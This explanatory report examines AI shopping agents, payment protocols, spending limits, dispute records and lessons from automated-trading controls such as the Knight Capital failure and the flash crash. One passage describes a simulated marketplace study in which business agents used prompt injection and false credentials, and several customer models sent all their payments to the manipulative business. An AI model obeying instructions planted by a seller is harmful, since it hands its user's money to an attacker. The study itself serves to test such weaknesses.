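In Stripe's one-cent weather purchase, the server's first response also contained an identifier for that request. Under the usual x402 scheme for USDC, a dollar stablecoin, the agent signs an authorisation that fixes the recipient, the amount, a time window and a one-time number. A company called a facilitator can check the authorisation and submit it to the blockchain for the server, but it can't change the amount or the recipient.

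The one-time number prevents anyone from collecting the same authorisation twice, but an agent can still sign a second one if the connection drops and the agent assumes the first payment failed. The x402 authorisation also doesn't describe the data being bought. If the server takes the cent and returns last week's forecast, the agent can prove that it paid, but the authorisation doesn't show what the server promised. Stablecoin payments are also hard to undo.

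These protocols also remove an approval that existed almost by accident. Kaliski explained that when an agent needed paid data, it used to have to ask its user to get an API key, a password that a program uses with a service. The user had to open an account and usually enter a card, so she learned that the agent wanted to spend money with that company. MPP replaces the key with a payment, which is far more convenient and means the agent no longer has to ask her.

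Asking her to approve each payment would be impractical. Guillaume Poncin, chief technology officer of the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, said in the same talk that a dollar buys thousands of API calls from his company, and that most of these protocols don't support such pricing well. If a dollar bought 5,000 calls, each would cost a fiftieth of a cent. A person who took three seconds to approve each call would need more than four hours to authorise one dollar of spending.

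The payments can still add up. An agent stuck in a loop that makes ten one-cent requests a second spends $360 an hour, or $2,880 during eight hours of sleep. The consent hook therefore has to move from the individual payment to the conditions under which the agent can pay at all:

| Where the person decides | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Putting $20 in the agent's wallet | The total loss | Automatic top-up removes the limit |
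| A $2 cap for each seller | The loss to any one seller | The agent can pay 50 sellers, $100 in all |
| A list of allowed payees | Who can receive money | The agent can't use a supplier it finds during the job |
| A maximum per hour | How fast money leaves | Slow waste continues |

Funding the wallet is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or on anyone recognising a bad purchase. It also gives the person a chance to check what the last $20 bought. A payee list is safer in theory, but it defeats much of the purpose of machine payments, since Kaliski argues for them on the grounds that nobody knows beforehand which data an agent will need.

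Stripe's payment tokens also support a seller cap, and Stripe has mentioned streaming payments, which suit long series of tiny charges. A *payment channel* is one way to build these. The agent locks $2 for one seller, which is the only amount the person has to approve. After each call, the agent signs a promise to pay the running total ($0.0002, then $0.0004, and so on). The seller collects only on the latest promise, so there is one settlement instead of thousands. If the data stops arriving, the agent stops signing and loses roughly the price of one call.

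### Experiments with bargaining agents

The traveller can't tell from a spending cap whether her agent bargained well. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents bargain over 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. One language model played the buyer and another the seller. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from below wholesale to above retail. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and small versions of Qwen2.5.

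Stronger models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Some buyers, mostly weaker models, agreed to prices above their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, so their principals would have saved money by buying at retail without negotiating. Other pairs negotiated without reaching a deal.

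Signed limits would deal with only part of this. If the traveller's ceiling is $300 and the hotel lists the room at $250, her wallet provider will stop a payment of $310 but not one of $280, even though her agent has bargained the price up by $30. A few lines of ordinary code could block any payment above the listed price.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built *Magentic Marketplace*, a market where 100 customer agents bought restaurant meals and home improvements from 300 business agents. Customer agents could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay. The businesses and customers were synthetic. The team measured welfare, roughly what the purchases were worth to the customers minus what they paid.

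The best models came close to the highest possible welfare with ideal search results, but did worse with realistic search and in larger markets. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. If real agents behave this way, hotels will compete to answer first, and the traveller will get a worse deal. She can't detect the problem from the final booking, which may look reasonable. An agent company could reduce the bias by having ordinary code collect several offers and shuffle them before showing them to the model.

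The team also let businesses try to manipulate customers with false credentials, claims of popularity and planted instructions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. Two customers with the same wallet limits could therefore have had very different protection, depending on their agent's model.

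Both experiments are simulations, and their models, all from 2025 or earlier, are several generations older than the agents on sale at the end of 2026. The overspending figures are the least likely to still apply, because current models are much better at keeping to a stated budget over a long task, and a wallet can enforce the budget anyway. The preference for first offers might have shrunk too, but finding out would require repeating the test.

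The unequal deals are more likely to last, because they depend on the gap between the two models, which may remain even as both improve. A hotel chain that negotiates thousands of times a day has good reason to pay for the best available model, while the traveller may be using the free one that came with her phone. Her consent to the $300 limit doesn't address this imbalance, and she can't easily notice it. A record of the listed price, the agreed price and the other offers would at least let her compare them.

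### When the seller's agent gets the price wrong

Sellers also need protection from their own agents. Suppose the hotel's agent quotes $29 for the $290 room. Once the hotel signs an AP2 order at that price, the order is firm evidence that the hotel agreed to it. The hotel's best safeguard is to keep the signing key away from its agent and have fixed code refuse any price below a floor. It could also send unusually low prices to staff for review. AP2 leaves these precautions to the merchant.

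If the hotel does sign, the law will usually attribute the offer to the hotel, and the dispute will depend on whether the buyer knew or should have known about the mistake. That is hard to decide when the buyer is also a machine. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated trades at about 250 times the market rate, in which the trading firm B2C2 sold some 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades, and that the trades were not void for mistake. The court judged B2C2's knowledge by that of the programmer who wrote its software, and found that he had not known that anybody would trade at those prices by mistake.

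That test made sense for a fixed program with one main author. A language model has thousands of contributors, none of whom considered hotel prices in that city. A court might instead look at the information the agent had. If the specialist had just collected forty quotes between $200 and $350, its log would be good evidence that $29 looked wrong. If it had also noted "probably an error, book quickly", the log would strongly support the hotel's case.

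A seller can also owe money for what its agent says before a customer places an order. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after he travelled, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It also found that he had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another.

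The tribunal might have been less generous to an agent, because an agent can read every page of a website in seconds. A traveller whose agent relied on a chatbot's promise could be told that the agent should have checked. That is a good reason to put anything important, such as a right to cancel, in the signed order instead of leaving it only in the conversation.

### The Meta and Sierra standard

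On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, a standard for contact between a person's agent and a business. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the partners. *Bret Taylor*, the co-founder's page on Sierra's website, dates version 1.0 to 13 November and describes the protocol as switched on for all Muse users and Shopify merchants.

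A business publishes a file listing how agents can reach it and what they may do. The standard's website, Personal Agent Protocol, gives the example of a hotel. Any agent may search for rooms, but it may see reservations only after its user signs in, and book a room only with the user's approval. The user signs in on the business's page and chooses what access to give. That access lasts until the user or the business revokes it, which is much longer than AP2 recommends for an open mandate.

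The first draft of the Personal Agent Protocol offered a choice between read-only and write access, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker. Version 1.0 is more precise. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the release, reproduces a sample file with separate permissions for seeing orders and for changing them. The file labels the second permission "irreversible". An agent company could use that label to decide when to ask the user, though it covers every change to an order, including changes the shop would be willing to reverse.

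Poppy makes handover to a person part of the conversation. The user's agent can talk to the business for her or let her talk to the business directly, and each side must state whether a person or an AI is speaking. In one of the three examples on Poppy's website, a customer whose internet connection keeps dropping reaches a person at the company. This arrangement is better than having two agents exchange messages while each principal assumes that the other is human. But businesses choose which channels to offer, and the company agent is optional, so the handover feature doesn't guarantee that a person will be available.

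Approval of purchases is less developed. Park reports that signed approvals, and payments tied to an approval, are planned but not yet available. For now, each business applies its own rules. When an agent requests a transfer from Mercury, a financial company, Mercury sends it only after the request passes the account's approval policy. Turkish Airlines lets an agent look for a business-class upgrade, but the passenger approves it before paying.

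A software kit from the company Datalayer suggests what signed approvals could look like. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an extension called Operations, in which the business proposes an action, the person approves that exact revision, and the business carries it out at most once. If a hotel changed the room after the person approved the booking, it would have to send a new revision. The extension also covers standing permissions, which the person approves with a limit on each term.

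Early adoption is patchy. On 17 November, Park found that three Shopify stores and Mercury were still publishing files in version 0.4, which an agent that supported only version 1.0 couldn't have used. There is also a rival protocol, PACT, which poppy.md lists as coming from Decagon and Instinct, although Instinct is also a Poppy partner.

In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, a consultant's comment on the launch, Neely (2026) points out that a protocol can establish who gets access without establishing who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. Neely also expects most customers to accept the default permissions, which gives whoever sets them a great deal of power. The default might determine whether the traveller's agent can only view her hotel booking or can also cancel it. If the hotel's agent then offers her agent a cheaper room on condition that it cancels the old one, she may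 not learn of the exchange until the confirmation arrives.

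## Limits, kill switches and halts in automated trading

Securities markets faced unattended buying long before shoppers did. Trading programs began sending orders within thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one, so brokers, exchanges and regulators adopted other forms of human control. A person approves the program and its limits before it trades. Fixed software checks every order against those limits, and people at several firms can stop the program or the whole market. Regulators wrote many of these rules after expensive failures, so there is unusually good evidence of how such controls fail.

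### A field that asks for a person

Investors and brokers exchange share orders through a messaging standard called FIX, which Fidelity Investments and Salomon Brothers began in 1992. A FIX order can contain a field called HandlInst, for "handling instructions". According to InfoReach, it dates from version 2.7 of the standard and has three values:

| Value | Meaning in the standard | A fund's order for 50,000 shares |
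|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated execution, no broker intervention | Goes straight to an electronic market |
| 2 | Automated execution, broker intervention allowed | Software, a trader or both may handle it |
| 3 | Manual order, best execution | Waits on the broker's desk for a trader |

The sender can add a point for human consent to an order by setting a single character. Gay explains in *tag 21 (HandInst)*, a thread on the FIX community's forum, that a customer sets the value to 3 when the order should stop at the desk for a trader to work by hand. That trader might notice that the order differs from the fund's usual 5,000 shares and call to check. But the trader works for the broker, so setting the field doesn't return the decision to the person who wanted the shares.

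The field was also less binding than it looks. When another user asked whether a 3 rules out automatic execution, Northey replied in *Handling Instructions* that the specification lets the two firms agree on how to use the field. Floor trading later declined, and a contributor to *Low-touch (execution only) orders* notes that the field, mandatory in version 4.2, became optional in 4.4 because an exchange that matches orders by computer has little use for it. Nasdaq's order specification requires brokers to enter 1 in the field on every order.

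Agent protocols could likewise keep a field for human review after the reviewers have gone. They also mostly leave it to the seller to request review. In UCP, for example, the shop sets a checkout to "requires_escalation". A field like HandlInst would let the buyer's agent ask for a person at the shop to look at an unusual order, such as a cake for someone with a severe allergy. This would be useful only if the shop stated beforehand whether it has anyone to read such orders.

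### Checks that the trading program can't change

Only members and subscribers can send orders to a US exchange or similar trading system. Other investors go through a broker, and some connect their own programs to the market under the broker's identifier. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made brokers responsible for checking all these orders before they reach the market. The rule, Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), is usually called Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject an order that

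- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- has an unreasonable price or size, alone or together with other orders over a short period; or
- looks like a duplicate.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

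The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains what exclusive control means in practice. Only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use another company's checking software if that company is independent of the customer. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone and trades it on paper may check it by hand, but if any electronic system helps to execute it, the checks must be automatic. A broker that uses separate checking systems for several exchanges must coordinate them. Otherwise, a customer could spend the full limit on each exchange, much as the grocery buyer's agent could exceed $300 by using two wallets.

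The customer can't be in charge of these controls, because a trader who is losing money has a reason to raise the limit. The trading program can't be either, because a fault in the program could also disable the check. AP2 keeps its checks separate from the agent for the same reason.

Brokers are supposed to control their own financial thresholds, but FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that let a trading venue set them. It also advises firms to make sure that temporarily raised thresholds return to their earlier values. A household that raised its grocery budget for a party could easily forget to lower it again, so an increase should expire automatically.

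The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to firms that trade with algorithms and to brokers that give others direct access. A firm must test a program away from its live systems. Before the program trades, someone designated by senior management must authorise it, and the firm must limit the number of different securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses.

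This resembles signing an open mandate, except that the designated person also approves the program and must approve any substantial update to it. AP2's open mandate names the agent's key, which can stay the same when the company replaces the model behind it. A buyer who signs a month-long mandate may therefore have a different model shopping for her by the third week without her approval.

Once the program is running, RTS 6 requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a *throttle*, which switches the system off after a strategy has run a preset number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm may send an order that a limit has blocked only in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it for that trade only.

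The trader in charge of the program and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader both watch it as it trades. Alerts must reach them within five seconds.

Finally, the firm must have a *kill switch*, a control that immediately blocks new orders from an automated system and cancels its open ones. RTS 6 requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which it calls "kill functionality", and separately requires arrangements for shutting the program down. The firm must also know which program, trader or client sent each order so that it can cancel the right ones. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, was asked in 2017 whether a single button had to cancel everything. It answered that a firm must be able to cancel any or all orders at once but does not have to merge all its systems to do so.

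| Control | Who holds it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the program and its first limits | A person designated by senior management | Before launch and after substantial updates |
| Credit, price and size limits | The broker or trading firm, outside the trading program | Before each order reaches the market |
| Throttle | Fixed software, with a designated person to restart trading | After too many repetitions |
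| Kill switch | The trading firm; a broker can also stop a client's orders | In an emergency |
| Price bands and halts | Exchanges, under published rules | When prices move too far |
| Annulment | Exchange officials | After the trade |

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. One morning in 2012, its software made share trades that nobody had asked for over 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to 2003.

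Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer order into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, that kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not stop sending orders by itself once it was switched on.

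In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code to them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did.

| Time on 1 August | What happened |
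|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Knight's systems send staff 97 e-mails that mention SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Orders with the reused flag start Power Peg on the eighth server. |
| Soon after | Senior staff notice a large position building up in an account for unmatched trades. |
| During the next 45 minutes | Engineers look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which starts Power Peg there too. |

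SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. This left Knight with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. The prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

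Knight had limits and people watching. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, raised no alerts, and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, but had too few checks on the orders it sent out. One part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

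The missing safeguard was a firm-wide limit that stopped orders automatically, placed after the last program that could make a mistake. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. A working limit at that level would have reduced the loss from $460 million to about $140,000, assuming that losses grew in proportion to the positions. People would still have had to find the fault, but they could have looked for it with the system off.

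Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was live, and one of their repairs made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. That guidance has to exist beforehand, because staff can't easily write it while the firm is losing $10 million a minute and they don't know why.

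A kill switch triggered at 9:35 would have prevented most of the loss, but it wouldn't have undone the purchases Knight had already made. Exchanges decide whether to cancel trades, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's failure began inside one firm. In the flash crash two years earlier, many firms' safety measures worked separately and together made matters worse.

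At 2:32 in the afternoon, a large investor's program started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. A person had limited its sales to 9% of recent trading volume, but that let it sell faster as trading grew more frantic. The program had no limit on price or time.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes what investigators found in the trading records. Offers to buy E-Mini futures had totalled about 100,000 contracts that morning. By 2:40 p.m. they were down to 15,000, and a few minutes later to about 1,000. The price fell 5% in five minutes. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares all day then stopped, because their systems had hit internal limits or their staff suspected that the prices on their screens were wrong. With so few buyers left, some shares traded for a penny. Procter & Gamble fell by 36%, although buyers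 could have had it at a 23% discount a minute earlier. Most prices recovered within minutes.

Each firm's decision to stop trading was sensible by itself. But as Berman explains, the firms' private pauses began at different times and worked in different ways, so those still trading had hardly anyone to trade with.

After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 level. If a share had been worth $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16.10 stood because it was just within that limit. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were cancelled, while many others at badly depressed prices stood.

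Traders told investigators that during the crash they had also worried about exchanges cancelling their trades. A firm that buys a share at a low price and resells it can lose heavily if an exchange later cancels only the purchase. The power to cancel trades, which exists to protect people, therefore gave some firms another reason to stay out of the market when buyers were most needed.

### Preventing bad trades instead of annulling them

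Exchanges responded by trying to stop absurd trades from happening. Under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down, each US share may trade only within a band around its recent price:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average over the previous five minutes. For shares priced above $3, the LULD Plan sets the band for most of the day at 5% above and below the reference price for larger companies and 10% for smaller ones. If a large company's reference price is $25, its shares can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. When the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and every other exchange must pause too, which addresses the uncoordinated stops of 2010.

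Separate halts cover the whole market. StoneX lists the triggers as one-day falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two pause trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends it for the day.

With the bands in place, exchanges could promise that most trades would stand. NYSE Arca's filing in the Federal Register (2022), which copies a change the SEC had already approved for another exchange, largely ends the review of "clearly erroneous" trades made inside the bands during regular hours. The exchange argued that preventing a bad trade protects investors better than cancelling it. Review remains available mainly for trades the bands don't cover, trades that a fault at the exchange let through outside the bands, and some cases in which the reference price was wrong.

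One of NYSE Arca's examples shows how a system can set the wrong reference price. A share trades at $20, and a large buy order pushes it to the top of its band at $22, which triggers a pause. The buyer cancels. When trading resumes, the only quotes left are an offer to buy at $10 and an offer to sell at $90, so the system takes the midpoint, $50, as the new reference price and calculates a band of $45 to $55. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who buys within that band pays more than twice the share's earlier price. An exchange officer can then reset the reference price to $22 and cancel trades too far from it.

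The bands also apply only between 9:30 and 4:00, so exchanges still review trades made outside those hours. This exception will matter more as US share trading moves towards a 23-hour day. A survey by SIFMA, a trade association, found gaps in firms' readiness for the longer day in November 2026.

### Whether halts calm a market

A halt gives people time to check whether a price is real, find money and place new orders. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt.

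The flash crash is the best argument for short halts. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price started to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. Individual shares, which had no common pause, kept falling.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the market and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day, reaching the second within minutes of reopening. It hit both again three days later, ending trading for the day in less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the system and blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt stops them. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately.

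Many separate halts can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,529 trading halts in US securities, according to an exchange executive quoted by Markets Media. In response, the exchanges planned to reduce the number of pauses and standardize how trading reopens.

A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered the US market-wide trading halt on four days in March 2020. A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading, though the index still closed more than 7% down on three of those days. Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts, and investors had real reasons to sell as the pandemic spread, so those losses don't prove that the halts failed.

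These episodes suggest that halts work best against confusion and faulty orders, which a few seconds or minutes can clear up. Halts help much less when people have good reasons to sell, and a badly placed trigger can give them another reason to. This is fairly encouraging for shopping agents, because their most likely emergency is a faulty program.

### Who could stop a shopping agent

A shopping agent could have an error like Knight's. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, an update makes the agent treat every successful grocery order as a failure and place it again. The agent has 90,000 users, each of whom has given it standing permission to spend $300 a month, and the average basket costs $40. If each user's order goes through one extra time over 45 minutes, the agent places 2,000 unwanted orders a minute, worth $80,000 a minute. Spread over 5,000 shops, the total is 18 extra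 orders per shop, which no shop is likely to notice.

The users' budgets help, because a wallet provider that keeps count would refuse an eighth $40 basket, but seven baskets for each of 90,000 users still cost $25.2 million. AP2's limits apply to one buyer at a time, whereas Rule 15c3-5 also requires a limit on the broker's own total. Knight had no working limit on its total, and AP2 doesn't have one for an agent company.

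Trading is easier to halt in an emergency in securities markets than in online shopping. A share trades on a small number of exchanges that use the same price calculation and the same clock, so one exchange can halt it on all of them. Brokers are licensed, and an exchange can cut one off. Online shopping has no central venue, and anyone can run an agent. It also has no reference price, since shops may charge different prices for the same shoe.

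Finding out what went wrong also takes longer when trading is spread across many places. After the flash crash, investigators had the E-Mini records, which came from a single exchange, within a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges that use different record formats, and combining those records took a dedicated team three months. Combining records from thousands of shops would be much harder. This is one reason for the common order records described in the next section.

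Three kinds of company could stop the grocery agent on a large scale:

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Every order its agents place | The agents themselves, however they pay | It may have caused the fault, and it loses sales by stopping |
| Wallet provider | Its own customers' payments, from any agent | New payment tokens | It misses other wallets and can't see the goods |
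| Card network | Payments from all wallets that use its cards | Payments it can recognise as the agent's | It can't single out payments without an agent label, and misses stablecoins |

Of the three, the agent provider can act fastest and most completely, because only it sees all 2,000 extra orders a minute and can stop an agent from typing card details into a shop's web form. Every agent provider should have a kill switch that works outside the model and a written rule for when to use it. Knight also controlled its own systems and knew them better than anyone else, yet it kept trading for 45 minutes. A company that doesn't understand what has gone wrong in its systems may not use the switch, and the switch may not work if an attacker has taken those systems over.

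The wallet provider is therefore the closest equivalent to the broker under Rule 15c3-5, because it sits between the agent and the money and the agent can't change its limits. It should cap the total that each agent company's agents can spend in a short period across all its customers, and stop issuing new tokens when orders repeat. A person at the wallet provider would then have to restart the issuing of tokens. If six wallets shared the grocery users equally, each would receive about 333 extra orders a minute. Most would be identical to a recent order from the same customer, which should be easy to detect.

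A limit on total purchases alone would cause false alarms. When a shop releases a limited-edition shoe at three in the morning, thousands of agents may buy it in the same minute, and the limit would block orders just when sleeping buyers need them to go through. Most of those buyers want only one pair, whereas the grocery fault repeats purchases for the same person. A throttle triggered by repeated purchases within an account would therefore let most of the shoe orders through. It would also fail to stop a fault that bought each user one wrong item, and probably nobody would find that fault until customers complained.

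Incentives are a harder problem. A broker has good reason to block a customer's wild orders because it may have to pay for them, and under RTS 6 it remains responsible for trades that clients send through it. A wallet provider may be able to pass the cost of unwanted groceries to the shop, the bank or the buyer, so it would gain little from building a throttle. Regulators or card networks could require one, as the SEC did of brokers.

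Card networks should be the last to intervene, for faults that affect several wallets at once. A network that blocked every payment from a popular agent would also stop legitimate purchases, and its staff would decide with less information than the agent provider has. The network could still publish its triggers in advance and pass a warning from one wallet provider to the others, so that they don't stop at different times, as trading firms did in 2010.

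Agents that hire other agents add a complication that RTS 6 already addresses for brokers. If a broker's client lets its own clients trade through the same connection, the broker must be able to tell those clients' orders apart, though it needn't know who the clients are. A wallet provider that could tell agents apart in the same way could stop a faulty hotel-booking agent and leave the traveller's other agents running.

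Stopping a shopping agent usually does less harm than stopping a trading firm, because most households can wait an hour for groceries. It can still leave a purchase half finished, such as a trip with a train ticket and no hotel room. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down a trading program without disrupting the market, and a shopping agent's kill switch needs a similar plan. The switch should block new purchases, cancel unused payment tokens, and send each user a list of what the agent has and hasn't bought. Shops would still have to cancel or refund the orders they had already accepted, because no exchange official can annul them all at once.

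## Records that show who authorised what

Once somebody has stopped a faulty agent, somebody still has to work out which of its purchases the buyers wanted. A single bad order raises the same question. Suppose the gold sneaker arrives in a women's 7. The buyer may have asked for a 7, the agent may have recorded the wrong size, the shop may have accepted an order it should have refused, or the warehouse may have packed the wrong box. A dispute handler needs records of five things to tell these apart:

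| What the handler must establish | What AP2 records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What she asked for | The limits she signed | Her own words |
| What she saw | The content of the mandates | How the screen displayed it |
| What she signed | The mandates and their signatures | Independent proof that she agreed, if the agent company signed for her |
| What the agent did | The order and payment it approved | The search, and the offers it rejected |
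| What the shop delivered | An order number | The contents of the box |

### Two mandates and two receipts

The checkout mandate and the payment mandate each have a receipt. The shop's checkout receipt gives the result, the time and an order number. The processor's payment receipt gives a payment number and can add confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. Each receipt also contains a hash of its mandate.

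In a dispute, AP2 requires these checks:

1. Verify the checkout mandate as the shop should have done, including any limits the buyer signed.
2. Recompute the hash of the shop's signed order.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of this checkout mandate.
4. Verify that the payment mandate belongs to this order, using the order's hash.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of this payment mandate.

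To trace the wrong shoe, the handler can start with the shop's signed order. If it lists a women's 9, the warehouse probably made the mistake. If it lists a 7 but the buyer's open mandate allowed only a 9, the shop accepted an order it should have refused. If the open mandate also lists a 7, the buyer or her agent made the mistake before she signed, and AP2's records can't show which of them it was.

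The timestamps also help show when each mandate was signed. In AP2's sample files, the agent signs the payment mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates are created, and the checkout mandate six seconds later. These times come from the signers' own clocks, and some are optional in the mandate formats.

The shop and the shopping agent can each supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. The agent, wallet provider, card network and payment processor can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. Only the agent can supply all four records. The buyer isn't listed as a source for any of them, so if she complains about the agent company, she may have to ask that company for her evidence. The company can't change the records without invalidating the signatures, but it can lose the records or be slow to produce them.

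AP2 does not specify how records are kept, retrieved or used in disputes. A bank that holds the payment mandate has no standard way to request the matching order, although AP2 says an automated method would be very useful and suggests using the shared hash to look it up. AP2 also sets no minimum period for keeping records, so a shop could delete its copy before the thirty-day return period ends.

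To keep its records checkable, a company has to save the original mandates and the data needed to open their hidden fields, because a hash depends on the exact encoded text. If the company copies the price and product into a database and discards the originals, nobody can check the copied details.

### What the mandates leave out

AP2 describes verified mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That overstates what the buyer saw in the overnight purchase, because she saw her limits but never saw the order.

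The largest gap in these records is the buyer's conversation with her agent. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a signed clearing process for agent purchases that would narrow this gap by putting a plain-language statement of the task in the same signed record as the acceptance criteria. If the statement read "women's 9" and the product code meant a 7, whoever handled a complaint could see the mistake. An agent company could get a similar result under AP2 by adding a hash of the buyer's request to the mandate and keeping the text private unless she complained. The hash would stop the company from changing the text later, but the buyer would still have to check that the text was accurate when she signed.

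The offers an agent rejected are harder to record well. A list of their sellers, prices and times is useful evidence in a complaint about overpaying. A model's written reasons for its choice are weaker evidence, since they may not describe what produced the choice. Even an accurate log covers only the shops the agent visited.

A signature on an order cannot prove what was in the parcel. A carrier's scan shows that the parcel arrived, and the buyer's photograph shows a size 7 shoe, but neither shows that the shoe came from that parcel. Returning the shoe for inspection may settle the dispute more cheaply than any addition to the protocol.

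*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) finds no common standard for this evidence. It suggests that regulated payments will need one structured record linking the mandate, budget, counterparty, quote and payment to the policy version in force, delivery receipt, reconciliation record and any escalation outcome. AP2 covers most of the first five items but little of the rest. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also aims to link the consumer's identity, instructions and transaction outcome in a single record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, although a successful transaction can still deliver the wrong item.

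### Grading evidence before money moves

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan separate whether an agent had permission to act from whether it did what the buyer wanted. RAILS would have a neutral body decide the second question and then instruct the payment system. It grades each piece of evidence by where it came from:

| Class | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's own unverified report | Its note that the shop promised 30-day returns |
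| SIGN | A signed statement by the agent | A closed mandate signed with the agent's key |
| WIT | A signed statement by an outside witness | An independent capture of the shop's page |
| REC | A signed receipt from a system with no stake | A carrier's delivery record |
| ATT | An attestation from protected hardware | A certified log of the checks that ran |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof of correctness | Proof that a program applied the spending limit |

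The grades rise down the table, except that WIT and REC have no order between them, because watching an event and processing a transaction establish different facts. The parties set a minimum grade, the *floor*, in advance. Several verifiers, human or automated, then vote, and each declares the evidence it used. In the reference version, verifier i has this weight:

weight_i = W_i if its evidence meets the floor, and 0 otherwise

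W_i reflects the verifier's past reliability. The evidence as a whole gets the highest grade that every item meets, so a verifier can't combine weak items into strong evidence.

The rule gives verifiers a reason to ignore useful evidence, or to use it without declaring it. If the floor is REC, a verifier's vote counts when she relies only on a carrier's record, but not when she also relies on an independent capture of the shop's page, because that lowers her evidence to SIGN. RAILS assumes honest declarations and treats false ones as an attack.

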